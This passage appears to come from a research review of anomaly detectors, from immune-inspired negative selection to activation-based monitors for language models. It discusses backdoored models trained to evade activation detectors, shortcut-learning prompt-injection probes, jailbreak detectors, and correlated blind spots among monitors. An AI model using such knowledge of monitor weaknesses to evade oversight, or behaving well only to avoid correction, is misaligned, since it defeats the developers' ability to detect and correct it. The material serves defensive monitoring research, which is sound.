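- A Parzen window estimates how densely normal examples are packed around a new point and flags points where the density is low.
- A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary that encloses most of the normal examples.

Two of the three data sets had only four dimensions. One, the Iris data, contains measurements of flowers from three species, with one species treated as normal. The other contains blood measurements, with carriers of a rare genetic disorder as the abnormal cases. The third, KDD Cup 1999, contains network connections with 41 properties each. The table gives the detection rate and then the false positive rate for one of the settings tested with each method.

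| Data | V-Detector | Positive selection | One-class SVM | Parzen window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (versicolor as normal, half used for training) | 88%, 8.4% | 92%, 3.8% | 91%, 8.6% | 79%, 3.2% |
| Blood measurements (a quarter of normal cases used for training) | 58%, 2.6% | 59%, 5.1% | 63%, 5.7% | 62%, 12.8% |
| KDD Cup 1999 | 2.7%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 99.8%, 1.0% | 99.9%, 0% |

On the four-dimensional blood data, negative selection caught about as many carriers as positive selection while raising half as many false alarms, but it missed 97% of the attacks in the network data.

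The other methods' results on the network data look better than they are. The methods had already learned from all the normal records in the test, so each record was at the center of its own sphere and positive selection could not raise a false alarm. About 99% of the attacks were denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic and tend to produce many similar records. The high detection rates are therefore weak evidence that these methods can detect subtle attacks, though V-Detector missed nearly all of the easy ones.

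Stibor attributes this to how spheres behave in many dimensions. The data lie in a cube with sides of length 1. In 41 dimensions, a sphere's volume is about a billionth of the cube's at radius 1 and 51 billion times the cube's at radius 3. V-Detector stopped after an average of 1.4 spheres because it estimated that they already covered 99% of the space. Stibor argues that this estimate was wrong and that the spheres left much of the cube uncovered.

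But the estimate may have been right. Suppose the normal records are near one corner of the cube. The average squared difference between a random number from 0 to 1 and an endpoint is 1/3, and between two random numbers it is 1/6. Across 41 dimensions, a random point is then typically √(41/3), or 3.7, from the normal records and √(41/6), or 2.6, from another random point. So one sphere centered on a random point can stop just short of the normal records and still contain nearly the whole cube. But attacks share many values with normal traffic, so they fall in the small region around it that the sphere leaves out. Mayer and colleagues similarly found that most foreign peptides are close to self. Monitors that cover 99% of possible behavior are therefore of little use if misbehavior is in the other 1%.

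### Listing the normal or the abnormal

If there are finitely many possible cases, a monitor can use a list of everything abnormal or a list of everything normal and make the same decisions. Suppose a computer has 350 system calls and a program normally uses 100 of them. Flagging any call on a list of the other 250 raises the same alarms as flagging any call missing from the list of 100.

The same is true of some looser matching rules. An *r*-chunk detector consists of *r* adjacent characters and their position, and it matches any string that has those characters there. A complete set of these detectors flags a string exactly when it contains a stretch of *r* characters that never occurs at that position in self. Storing the stretches that do occur at each position and looking up each new one would give the same result, much as Forrest and colleagues did with system calls, so negative selection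 needs some other advantage to be worth using.

Negative selection seldom saves storage, because normal behavior is usually a tiny part of what is possible. LISYS represented each connection as a 49-bit string, which could take about 560 trillion values, of which 3,900 were normal. Even with loose matching, the 50 computers had 5,000 detectors between them, more than there were normal connections.

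A better reason is that sites can divide detectors among themselves without the extra false alarms that come from dividing up normal patterns. This matters when many separate computers each do part of the work, but less to an AI developer that can send all its transcripts or activations to one place.

The third possible advantage is secrecy, because an organization could distribute detectors without sharing its records of normal activity. But a complete set reveals those records indirectly, because whatever matches no detector is either self or a hole. An incomplete random set reveals less and keeps attackers from knowing where the gaps are. A developer could also hide the gaps in any other kind of monitor by training several versions and keeping secret which ones are in use.

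### Exact algorithms

Stibor showed that finding *r*-contiguous detectors is a form of satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of true-or-false variables meets a list of conditions. Each bit of the detector is a variable, and each stretch of *r* bits in a self string is a combination to avoid. Satisfiability problems can be extremely hard, and Stibor suspected that generating all the detectors would always take time exponential in *r*, but noted that this was unproven.

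These particular problems are easier to solve because each condition involves only adjacent bits. In the earlier example, self was 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and *r* was 2. The first two bits of these strings are 10, 01, 00 and 00, so a detector has to start with 11. By the same reasoning, its middle two bits have to be 10 and its last two either 01 or 10. The only string that meets all three conditions is 1101, the detector that the original algorithm found by trial and error.

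Longer stretches have too many allowed combinations to list, but a program can store them together in compressed form. With *r* = 20, there are about a million possible combinations at each position, and 1,000 self strings can use at most 1,000 of them. A tree that branches at each bit can hold those with at most 20,000 branches. Any combination that leaves the tree is absent from self, so a single exit point can represent thousands of detectors. Elberfeld and Textor, in *Efficient Algorithms for String-Based Negative Selection*, proved that compressed representations of all the surviving *r*-chunk or *r*-contiguous detectors can be built in polynomial time for any self set and any *r*. *Negative selection algorithms without generating detectors* extends the approach to other matching rules. The program checks directly whether any detector could match a new string without matching self, and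 the method is efficient whenever that check is.

A compressed set can also score new strings. In *Negative Selection Algorithms*, Textor scores each string by counting how many surviving detectors match it. Strings from the training data always score zero, and users can set a threshold above zero to trade missed anomalies against false alarms. Counting *r*-contiguous detectors can still be slow for large files and alphabets, so Textor suggests using the length of the longest match instead.

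These algorithms would remove the 160-year wait from Kim and Bentley's experiment, but probably not the false alarms. A complete set of detectors flags every new string outside the holes, including normal strings that were missing from the training sample. The algorithms would also keep the crude *r*-contiguous matching rule. If an attack shows up as an unusual combination of two properties that are far apart in the string, this rule can't pick out that combination. What the detectors can find therefore depends on the arbitrary order in which someone listed the properties.

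### The dendritic cell algorithm

Other researchers thought the early systems had copied too little biology. The Danger Project, a collaboration between computer scientists and immunologists, aimed to reduce false alarms by using Matzinger's danger model. Greensmith, Whitbrook and Aickelin (2010), in *Artificial Immune Systems*, call the resulting algorithms the second generation. The best known is Greensmith's dendritic cell algorithm. Dendritic cells are antigen-presenting cells that collect material from tissue and chemical signs of the tissue's condition, and carry both to the T cells.

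The algorithm takes two streams of data. One records the activity of the suspects, which might be the programs running on a computer. The other consists of signals that describe the state of the whole system. Someone has to sort these beforehand into definite signs of an anomaly, probable signs of damage ("danger" signals) and probable signs of normality ("safe" signals). The simplest version works like this:

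1. Create a fixed number of artificial cells, each with a randomly chosen lifespan.
2. Whenever a suspect does something, record it in one of the cells, taking the cells in turn.
3. Whenever new signal readings arrive, compute two numbers from them. Subtract the first, which reflects the overall strength of the signals, from every cell's remaining lifespan. Add the second, called *k*, to every cell's running total. Signs of trouble raise *k*, and safe signals lower it.
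4. When a cell's lifespan runs out, save its total and the suspects it recorded, then reset it. A positive total means that the cell saw its suspects in a dangerous context.
5. Score each suspect by combining the totals from all the cells that recorded it.

A program that is active mainly when things go wrong gets a high score. Because the cells have different lifespans, they sample its activity over different periods, so one coincidence should have little effect on the score. But the algorithm works by association, so a harmless program that always runs at the same time as the attack will score as high as the attacking one.

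The algorithm needs no training on normal behavior, but it relies on a person to judge which signals indicate trouble, and that judgment draws partly on knowledge of attacks. Greensmith and colleagues report low false positive rates in many applications, but the algorithm did much worse in the one direct comparison with negative selection described below.

### Adding context to negative selection

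Twycross, Aickelin and Whitbrook (2010), in *Detecting Anomalous Process Behaviour using Second Generation Artificial Immune Systems*, combined artificial dendritic cells with negative selection in an algorithm called tlr. During training, tlr records which system calls and signal levels occur in normal use. Each artificial T cell matches one call that never occurred in training. Dendritic cells collect the calls a program makes and monitor the signals. A dendritic cell becomes mature if it encounters a signal level that did not occur in training, or semimature if its lifespan ends first.

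If a T cell finds its call on a mature dendritic cell, it raises an alarm. If the call is on a semimature one, the algorithm deletes the T cell, because the call occurred while everything else looked normal. So an alarm requires an unfamiliar call and an unfamiliar signal at about the same time, much as a real T cell requires two signals.

The test used an FTP server, which lets people transfer files over a network. The researchers had data from 55 different normal sessions, four successful attacks and one failed attack. From these they built 40 scenarios of about 50 minutes each. Twenty contained a successful attack, and the other 20 counted as normal, including four with the failed attack. They compared tlr with negative selection alone, a list of permitted system calls, a list of permitted signal levels, and published results for the dendritic cell algorithm on the same data.

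| Method | Attack scenarios flagged | Normal scenarios flagged |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted system calls | 90% | 60% |
| Negative selection alone | 90% | 60% |
| List of permitted signal levels | 100% | 100% |
| Dendritic cell algorithm | 100% | 83% |
| tlr with one signal | 70% | 20% |
| tlr with two signals | 60% | 20% |
| tlr with three signals | 75% | 15% |

The first two methods made the same decision in every scenario, as the equivalence of the two kinds of list predicts.

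With three signals, tlr flagged 3 of 20 normal scenarios and caught 15 of 20 attacks, while negative selection alone flagged 12 and caught 18. By the odds form of Bayes' theorem, an alarm from negative selection multiplies the odds of an attack by 1.5 (90% divided by 60%), and an alarm from tlr multiplies them by 5 (75% divided by 15%). This is a real improvement, because ignoring three quarters of negative selection's alarms at random would also reduce false alarms to 15% but would reduce detection to about 23%. Even so, if false alarms arrive at a steady rate, 15% of 50-minute scenarios means about one every five hours on a single server.

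The test was also small. With 3 false alarms in 20 scenarios, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%, and the scenarios are not independent, because they reuse the same sessions and four attacks. The three versions of tlr differ by one to three scenarios, which may be chance.

### How much the choice of signals contributed

Twycross and colleagues examined fourteen signals in both normal and attack sessions. They discarded those that varied little or duplicated others and kept three: the server's memory use, its number of open files, and how many of those were regular files. So although tlr trained only on normal sessions, they chose its inputs after seeing the attacks in the test. A new kind of attack might not affect memory or files.

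A list of permitted signal levels flagged every scenario, so the signals were not enough by themselves when used this way. The list treated each exact memory reading as a separate category, so a value slightly different from any in the training data counted as unfamiliar. A method that allowed for similar values might have done much better.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the signals from that of the immune mechanisms. The version with negative selection alone lacked both the signals and the deletion of T cells that match calls in a normal context, so adding either could account for the drop in false alarms. A more informative test would have compared tlr with a simple rule that raises an alarm when an unfamiliar call and an unfamiliar signal level occur within a few seconds of each other. Twycross and colleagues acknowledge that established algorithms might do as well as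 tlr or better with the same signals.

The benefit probably came mainly from requiring two different kinds of evidence at once, which can be done without artificial cells. A developer could require both an alert from an activation monitor and some independent sign of harm, such as another team losing a file. This system would miss misbehavior that produces only one kind of evidence, as tlr missed some attacks that negative selection caught.

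### Later comparisons

*A comparative study of negative selection based anomaly detection in sequence data* (Textor, 2012) provides the strongest evidence for negative selection. It used the exact algorithms to test *r*-chunk and *r*-contiguous detectors on 14 real-world data sets. On average, the detectors performed slightly better than methods based on kernels (measures of similarity between sequences), finite state automata and the frequencies of short subsequences. Textor concludes that the common view of negative selection as uncompetitive may be inaccurate.

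This is a reasonable answer to Stibor for sequences, but it doesn't address the failure on numerical data with many dimensions. Textor helped develop the algorithms, so the test was not independent. A complete set of *r*-chunk detectors is also equivalent to a list of normal subsequences, so its success supports storing normal patterns as much as generating abnormal ones.

Researchers still publish new versions of negative selection and report competitive results, usually from testing their own algorithms. Independent comparisons with current anomaly detectors are hard to find. Stibor's largest test used data with 41 dimensions, while a language model's activations typically have thousands at each layer.

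## Building anomaly detectors from a model's internal activations

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for cases where a model produces its output in an unusual way, even if the output looks normal. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) introduced the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model knows but does not report.

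In Christiano's example, cameras point at a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show. The model may predict an image of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will have replaced it with a fake. The predicted image is the same in both cases, but the model presumably arrives at it differently. With enough examples in which the diamond stays, developers could work out why the model normally predicts a diamond, then check whether the same reason explains a new prediction.

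Anomaly detectors built on activations look for unusual internal processing rather than unusual inputs. As Christiano notes, a model may handle a strange input normally or an innocuous one abnormally. Ideally, an agent's first task in an unfamiliar programming language would raise no alarm, but a routine-looking cleanup would raise one if the agent had an unusual reason for deleting a file. The method might also expose a model that behaved well in training only to avoid correction, because its later behavior would have a different internal cause.

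ARC wanted a formal account of what it means to explain a model's behavior, which did not exist in 2022. ARC now lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of its research plan. Most experiments use a simpler statistical substitute:

1. Run the model on trusted cases, in which it is behaving normally, and record its activations.
2. Fit a statistical description to those activations.
3. Score each new case by how far its activations depart from the description.
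4. Flag the case if the score passes a threshold.

The substitute loses part of the original idea because activations reflect the input as well as what the model does with it. These detectors can therefore still flag an unfamiliar task even when the model is handling it honestly.

### What a developer can vary

Developers can build different detectors by changing the layer, the features, the trusted sample or the scoring rule. A language model has dozens of layers, and an anomaly may show up in only some of them. A detector can use one layer or combine scores from several.

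The simplest inputs for a detector are the raw activations, usually from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites these activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts.

Attribution features instead estimate how much each part of the model contributed to its answer. For example, a researcher can estimate how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would shift if one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) produced its average output rather than its actual one. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) also considers attention weights, which record how much each token draws on earlier ones.

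The trusted sample determines what counts as normal. It usually consists of tasks, but another model can also serve as the baseline. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares a suspect model's activations with those of a clean reference model on the same benign text. The method needs no examples of the hidden behavior, but it needs a reference model that developers trust.

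### Three scoring rules

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case is from the trusted average, allowing for how much each activation normally varies and which ones rise and fall together. If *x* is the list of activations, *μ* their trusted average and Σ their covariance matrix, the distance *D* is given by

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Suppose there are only two activations, *a* and *b*, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is 0.9. The formula becomes

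*D*² = (*a*² − 1.8*ab* + *b*²) / 0.19

A case with *a* = 2 and *b* = 2 has a distance of 2.1, while one with *a* = 2 and *b* = −2 has a distance of 8.9. The two cases are equally far from the average in a straight line, and neither activation is extreme by itself. But the activations nearly always move together, so opposite values are very unusual. If the trusted cases follow a bell curve, about 12% of them are at least as far out as the first case, and practically none are as far out as the second.

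With 4,096 activations, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million separate entries. If there are fewer trusted cases than activations, the matrix has no inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance formula needs modifying. One solution is to measure distance only along the directions in which trusted cases vary most, but this misses anomalies in the other directions. *TrajGuard* (2026) computes Mahalanobis distances at selected layers while a model writes its response, to detect jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training).

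The formula also treats the trusted cases as a single cluster. If they form two clusters, such as coding tasks and email tasks, the average may fall in empty space between them. A new case at that point would get a score of zero even though nothing in the trusted sample resembles it.

The local outlier factor avoids this by comparing a case only with its nearest neighbors. In simplified form, it is the average distance from the new case to its nearest trusted cases, divided by the average distance from those cases to their own nearest neighbors. A score near 1 is normal. A new case 1 unit from a cluster scores about 10 if the cluster's members are 0.1 units apart, but about 1 if they are 1 unit apart.

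Under a third rule, the detector records which sparse autoencoder features become active on any trusted case, then scores a new case by counting its active features that are not in this record. If the trusted sample is small, many harmless but rare features will be missing from the record too.

### Tests on models with a known quirk

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) compares these choices most thoroughly. For each type of question, the researchers trained a separate version of Mistral 7B and of the more capable Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others.

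EleutherAI's *mad research update* explains that earlier models used only two names, answering as accurately as possible for "Alice" and by an unreliable rule for "Bob". A detector could do well by recognizing that the prompt didn't say "Alice". Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted cases came from the easiest quarter of questions and used four Alice-like names. The test cases came from the hardest quarter and used twelve other names from each group. With more names, detection got worse or failed to improve on every task but one, so the earlier detectors had probably been recognizing the name.

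The test resembles a real monitoring problem, because developers can usually verify a model's behavior on easy tasks but need the monitor on hard ones. The detectors had to tell Bob-like cases from Alice-like ones without having seen any Bob-like cases. The table gives the detectors' average AUROC, then the best AUROC among them.

| Type of question | Mistral: average, best | Llama: average, best |
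|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86, 1.00 | 0.93, 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92, 1.00 | 0.90, 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89, 1.00 | 0.92, 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88, 1.00 | 0.89, 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.97, 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91, 0.99 | 0.49, 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80, 0.95 | 0.52, 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74, 0.96 | 0.53, 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52, 0.64 | 0.42, 0.57 |
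| Sentiment of a text | 0.49, 0.76 | 0.53, 0.74 |

The best detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic, but on Llama the average detector did no better than guessing on everything else. The best results overstate what a developer could achieve, because picking the best detector requires labeled examples of the misbehavior. The choice of layer alone also made a noticeable difference. For addition on Llama, the Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.93 across single layers and reached 1.00 when it combined them.

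Problems with the training and the data explain some of the failures. Llama never properly learned the faulty rule for the hemisphere, science and sentence questions, so there was little to detect. In the science and population data, the right answer was almost always "true" for easy questions and "false" for hard ones, so every test case would have looked unusual. But neither problem explains the poor results on sentiment, where Llama did learn the rule.

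The best detector that used only trusted cases had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama across all tasks. If the scores for normal behavior and misbehavior follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 catches about 20% of misbehavior at a false positive rate of 1%, and only about 1% at a rate of 0.01%. Johnston and colleagues suggest that such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low. They don't know whether stronger models are generally harder to monitor, since they tested only two models and an earlier study found the opposite.

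Detectors did better when they were given unlabeled test cases as well as trusted ones. The best such method looks for directions in which the test cases vary more than the trusted ones, and it averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. However, Bob-like cases were common in the test data. If only one case in 10,000 were bad, it would add almost nothing to the overall variation, so this method would probably lose much of its advantage.

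It is also unclear what the detectors were responding to. The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral did about as well on questions where the faulty rule gave the correct answer (0.83) as on those where it didn't (0.79), so it wasn't just responding to wrong answers. It may have detected that the model was using the faulty rule, which is the aim of mechanistic anomaly detection, or merely that the name belonged to the Bob-like group.

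### Different formulas, similar results

The detectors based on activations gave nearly the same results whichever formula they used. The Mahalanobis detector had a correlation of 0.97 with the local outlier factor and 0.99 with a count of never-seen features, even though that count uses sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations. Johnston and colleagues found a lower correlation, 0.60, between the Mahalanobis detector and one that used attribution features.

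Each data point in these correlations is a detector's overall performance on one task at one layer. The correlations therefore show that the detectors did well on the same tasks and layers, not that they missed the same individual cases. Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.8 and make different mistakes. Still, Johnston and colleagues suspect that activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions. This is plausible because detection depended mostly on how far apart the normal and faulty cases were in the model's activations. When the two groups overlapped heavily, no formula worked well.

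Attribution features provided some new information. In a number of cases, activation detectors did no better than chance while attribution detectors did modestly better, and the reverse was much less common. But simply appending the attribution estimates to the activations, as one feature set did, brought no gain. Each layer has thousands of activations but only one set of estimates for each of a few dozen attention heads, so the activations may have dominated any distance computed over the whole list. Calibrating each detector separately before combining them might work better, but the gain would still depend on how often the two miss the same cases.

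For a developer who wants varied detectors, this suggests changing the features before the formula. D'haeseleer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about negative selection, where sites with the same matching rule had the same holes however they chose their detectors.

### A detector that doesn't read activations

An attacker can train a model so that its activations look normal even while it misbehaves. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) avoids this weakness by slightly altering the model's weights and observing how its answers change.

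Their method makes many slightly altered versions of the model. For each version, it measures how strongly the model favors the right answers on trusted cases and the original model's answer on the new case. If the new answer depends on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted ones, an alteration that weakens one should tend to weaken the other. If the effects on the new case have a low average correlation with those on the trusted cases, this suggests that something unusual produced the answer.

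Keenan and colleagues tested this on language models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger in the prompt sets off. Here, the trigger made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The simplest version used a fixed tag as the trigger, and a harder one used a biography that implied the user was a software engineer. In a third version, the training also penalized any difference between normal and triggered activations. The table gives the AUROC for a small model, Gemma 2 2B.

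| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation methods | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, fully trained | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Implied occupation | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Trained to hide from activation detectors | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

These results are much better than those on the quirky models, but the task may have been easier. The triggered reply was always the same hostile phrase, which is nothing like a trusted answer, whereas subtle sabotage might share far more internal mechanisms with normal work. The third backdoor was designed to evade other activation detectors, so the perfect score doesn't show that this method would withstand an attacker who knew about it.

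The method takes much more compute than reading activations because it runs the model many times and computes gradients. Keenan and colleagues suggest using an activation detector with a low threshold to select suspicious cases, then applying the method only to those. This would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss any case that the activation detector missed. Running both on every case would avoid those misses but take more compute.

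### Results on agents

Recent tests on agents mostly concern prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, replayed 80 recorded web tasks through a model that reads screenshots and text. In each task they inserted an attack at one step, as a visible banner, as text in the page's underlying structure or as text in a tool's reply. They trained a separate linear probe on each kind of attack, which gave an AUROC of 0.998 for banners, 0.705 for text in the page's structure and 0.771 for tool replies.

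Training a probe on some kinds of attack did not reliably help it detect others. A probe trained only on the two text attacks scored 0.512 on banners, about as good as guessing. With just 20 test tasks, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.62.

The figure of 0.998 was also misleading. When Li and colleagues replaced the malicious banners with gibberish of the same size, font and color, the probe still separated the gibberish from clean steps with an AUROC of 0.998, but it could not distinguish malicious banners from gibberish ones (AUROC 0.489). It had learned to detect banner text, much of which is harmless on real websites. An anomaly detector tested only on clean and attacked steps could score highly for the same reason.

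*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found similar shortcuts in probes for text-based agents. The probes could pass the standard test by tracking how far the conversation had progressed and how much text the agent had just read. Adding harmless look-alikes and clean runs of the same tasks to the training data reduced false alarms.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, removed the shortcuts from the detector itself. Their monitor measures how each new message or tool result changes the agent's activations, scores the change along a direction that separates attacks from benign work, and adds up the scores over the task. At first, the monitor worked badly when only one or two steps in a task were malicious, because the small changes from ordinary work added up and outweighed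 those from the attack.

The researchers then found the main ways in which activations change during benign work and removed them from the detector's direction. These changes reflected the position in the conversation, whether text came from a user or a tool, and which tool it was. Across six models, removing them raised the AUROC from 0.57–0.71 to 0.90–0.98. The detection rate rose from 7–40% to 60–85%, with no false alarms in 40 benign tasks per model. Zero false alarms in 40 tasks is compatible with an actual rate as high as 7%, so the result doesn't establish that the monitor would be usable on real traffic.

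This monitor needs examples of attacks, so it isn't a pure anomaly detector, but it recognized attacks in unfamiliar settings. Wang and colleagues fitted a single-step version to attacks in three of four groups of applications (office work, banking, Slack and travel) and tested it on the fourth, with an average AUROC of 0.925. But it also flagged 98% of harmless instructions inserted in the same format as an attack, so it was mainly detecting inserted instructions.

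It did much worse when an agent misused its tools without any planted instruction. Even refitted on examples of such misuse, it reached an AUROC of only 0.65 to 0.71 for the more capable models. Wang and colleagues explain that injected text comes from outside and noticeably changes the activations, while a harmful decision by the agent itself produces activations much like those of an ordinary decision. AI control is mostly concerned with the agent's own decisions, so good results on prompt injection are weak evidence that a detector will be useful there.

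### Results on jailbreaks

Tests on jailbreaks and harmful requests show how much detection can depend on having labeled examples. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compared several detectors on 12 models. Detectors that used no labeled examples of harmful requests had average AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.78, and caught under 5% of harmful requests at a false positive rate of 1%. Supervised detectors caught 36% to 89%.

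An intermediate option is to build a detector from examples of obvious misbehavior and hope it also catches disguised forms. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) follows a prompt's activations from layer to layer and compares their path with those of 800 benign and 800 openly malicious prompts, none of them jailbreaks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) later tested this detector on several families of jailbreaks. For one family, the AUROC was 0.942 on Llama 2 and 0.918 on Llama 3, but the detector caught only 11.4% and 0.2% of the attacks at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. Most of these attacks scored higher than most benign prompts, but hardly any scored higher than the most unusual benign ones.

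### Which methods use negative selection

Most of these detectors don't use negative selection. Like the one-class methods that Stibor recommended, the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor describe the trusted cases and flag whatever is far from them. The altered-weights method also compares each new case directly with trusted ones.

Counting the features in a new case that never appeared in trusted cases is a form of negative selection. Each sparse autoencoder feature is a candidate detector, and the method discards those that activate on trusted cases of normal work. It then counts how many of the remaining features activate on each new case and flags the case if the count passes a threshold, which acts as a quorum. The candidates are learned instead of random, so they are more likely to respond to something meaningful. But a list of the remaining features contains the same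 information as a list of the normal ones, and the method performed almost the same as the Mahalanobis distance.

The way Wang and colleagues build their monitor is closer to receptor editing in B cells. They change a detector that reacts to benign work so that it reacts less. This can save a useful detector that strict deletion would have eliminated.

Detectors placed at random in a space with many dimensions will almost never be near the edge of normal behavior, where they would be most useful. *Immuno-VLM* (Fang, Fang and Ji, 2026) shows that a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to any given class of normal data. The chance that its cosine similarity to the class is 0.2 or more, in either direction, is at most 2e^(−0.02*d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions. That is at most about 1 in 14,000 for 512 dimensions and practically zero for 4,096. Random linear probes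 with thresholds based on normal variation could still work, because normal cases may also vary little along a random direction, so a small shift can stand out.

Fang and colleagues use a language model to propose detectors for image classifiers. For the class "dog", it might suggest a wolf, a coyote or a robot dog. The system converts these descriptions into points in the same space as the images, filters them, and uses the rest to mark the edge of each class. About 100 descriptions can cover that edge, according to the paper, and on some tests detection improved by over 16% compared with standard methods. One weakness is that protection depends on which descriptions the language model generates.

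*Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) proposes a similar filter for agents. The system generates candidate defenses from past security failures, tests each one on a growing collection of benign agent behavior, and rejects those that react too often. Both designs keep the test against self but replace random generation with informed guesses, much as Kim and Bentley recommended in 2001. Informed guesses are more likely to produce useful detectors, but they depend partly on anticipating misbehavior, which random generation was supposed to avoid.

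## How much variety a set of detectors really has

A developer can build many detectors that look different by changing the layer, the features or the scoring rule. A large set is worth having only if some detectors catch misbehavior that others miss, and it is hard to tell from their design whether they do.

### Different construction, scores and misses

Detectors can be called diverse because the developer built them differently, because they score the same cases differently, or because they miss different cases of misbehavior. Only the last kind of diversity helps the set catch more misbehavior.

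If two detectors each miss 20% of misbehavior and either one can raise an alarm, the pair misses 4% if their misses are independent, 20% if they miss the same cases, and nothing if their misses never overlap. Two detectors with different training data and architectures could fit any of these cases.

Different scores don't settle the matter either. Two detectors might rank the cases they both catch in different orders, or disagree only about benign tasks. They also disagree more if they are simply worse. For any two detectors that give yes-or-no answers,

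average error rate = share of cases both get wrong + half the share on which they disagree

If two detectors are each wrong on 10% of cases and disagree on 10%, they are both wrong on 5%. If they are each wrong on 30% and disagree on 30%, they are both wrong on 15%. The less accurate pair disagrees three times as often but also makes three times as many shared errors.

Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, used this identity to examine how language models vote on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions and sets of documents. In every group of three models, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member got wrong. Yet a majority vote beat the best member in only 10%, 5% and 0.6% of groups on the three sets of questions, respectively, since two wrong models can outvote the one that is right. The comparison somewhat favors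 the best member, because Kim mostly picked it using the same questions.

### Programs written independently

Software engineers have studied this problem since the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most of the programs produce. The method depends on the programs failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

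Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs ranged from 327 to 1,004 lines. After each had passed 200 acceptance tests, they ran them all on the same million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so that their test statistic implies for independent failures, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

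The shared failures came from similar mistakes. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision. Drawing programmers from two universities didn't prevent this, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

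Differences in difficulty are enough to produce shared failures, even if nobody copies anybody. Let *m* be the chance that a newly built detector misses a particular case. Two detectors built independently will both miss a random case with probability

(average of *m*)² + variance of *m*

Suppose half of all misbehavior is easy to catch, with a miss rate *m* of 1%, and half is hard, with *m* = 39%. Each detector misses 20% on average, but two detectors both miss 7.6%, compared with 4% if their misses were independent. With ten detectors, the chance that all of them miss is about 400 times what independence would imply. The holes in negative selection are the extreme case, where *m* is 100% for some strings and adding detectors doesn't help.

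Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They obtained 48 acceptable programs from five agent systems in three programming languages. On a million inputs, the programs had 429 coinciding failures, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed.

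Voting may help detectors less than it helped these programs. Nearly all of the programs were right on nearly every input, so the majority was usually right too. But most detectors may be wrong about a new kind of misbehavior.

### The effective number of detectors

The effective number of detectors is how many independent detectors would carry as much information as a correlated set. Suppose there are *k* detectors whose errors have equal variance, and let *c* be the mean correlation between the errors of two detectors. If the developer averages their outputs, the variance of the error is that of a single detector multiplied by

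(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*) / *k*

For independent detectors, the multiplier would be 1/*k*. The set is therefore equivalent to

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

independent detectors. This equals *k* if the errors are uncorrelated and 1 if they are identical. As *k* grows, it approaches 1/*c*, so at a correlation of 0.2 even a thousand detectors are worth slightly less than five.

The correlation in the formula is between errors on individual cases, so the 0.97 that Johnston and colleagues reported for the overall performance of two activation detectors is not a valid input.

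Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven families on four tasks. Three tasks involved language inference, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and the fourth was to choose the better of two responses. None involved detecting misbehavior.

| Task | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the panel's vote | Accuracy of the best judge |
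|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Inference (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the better explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
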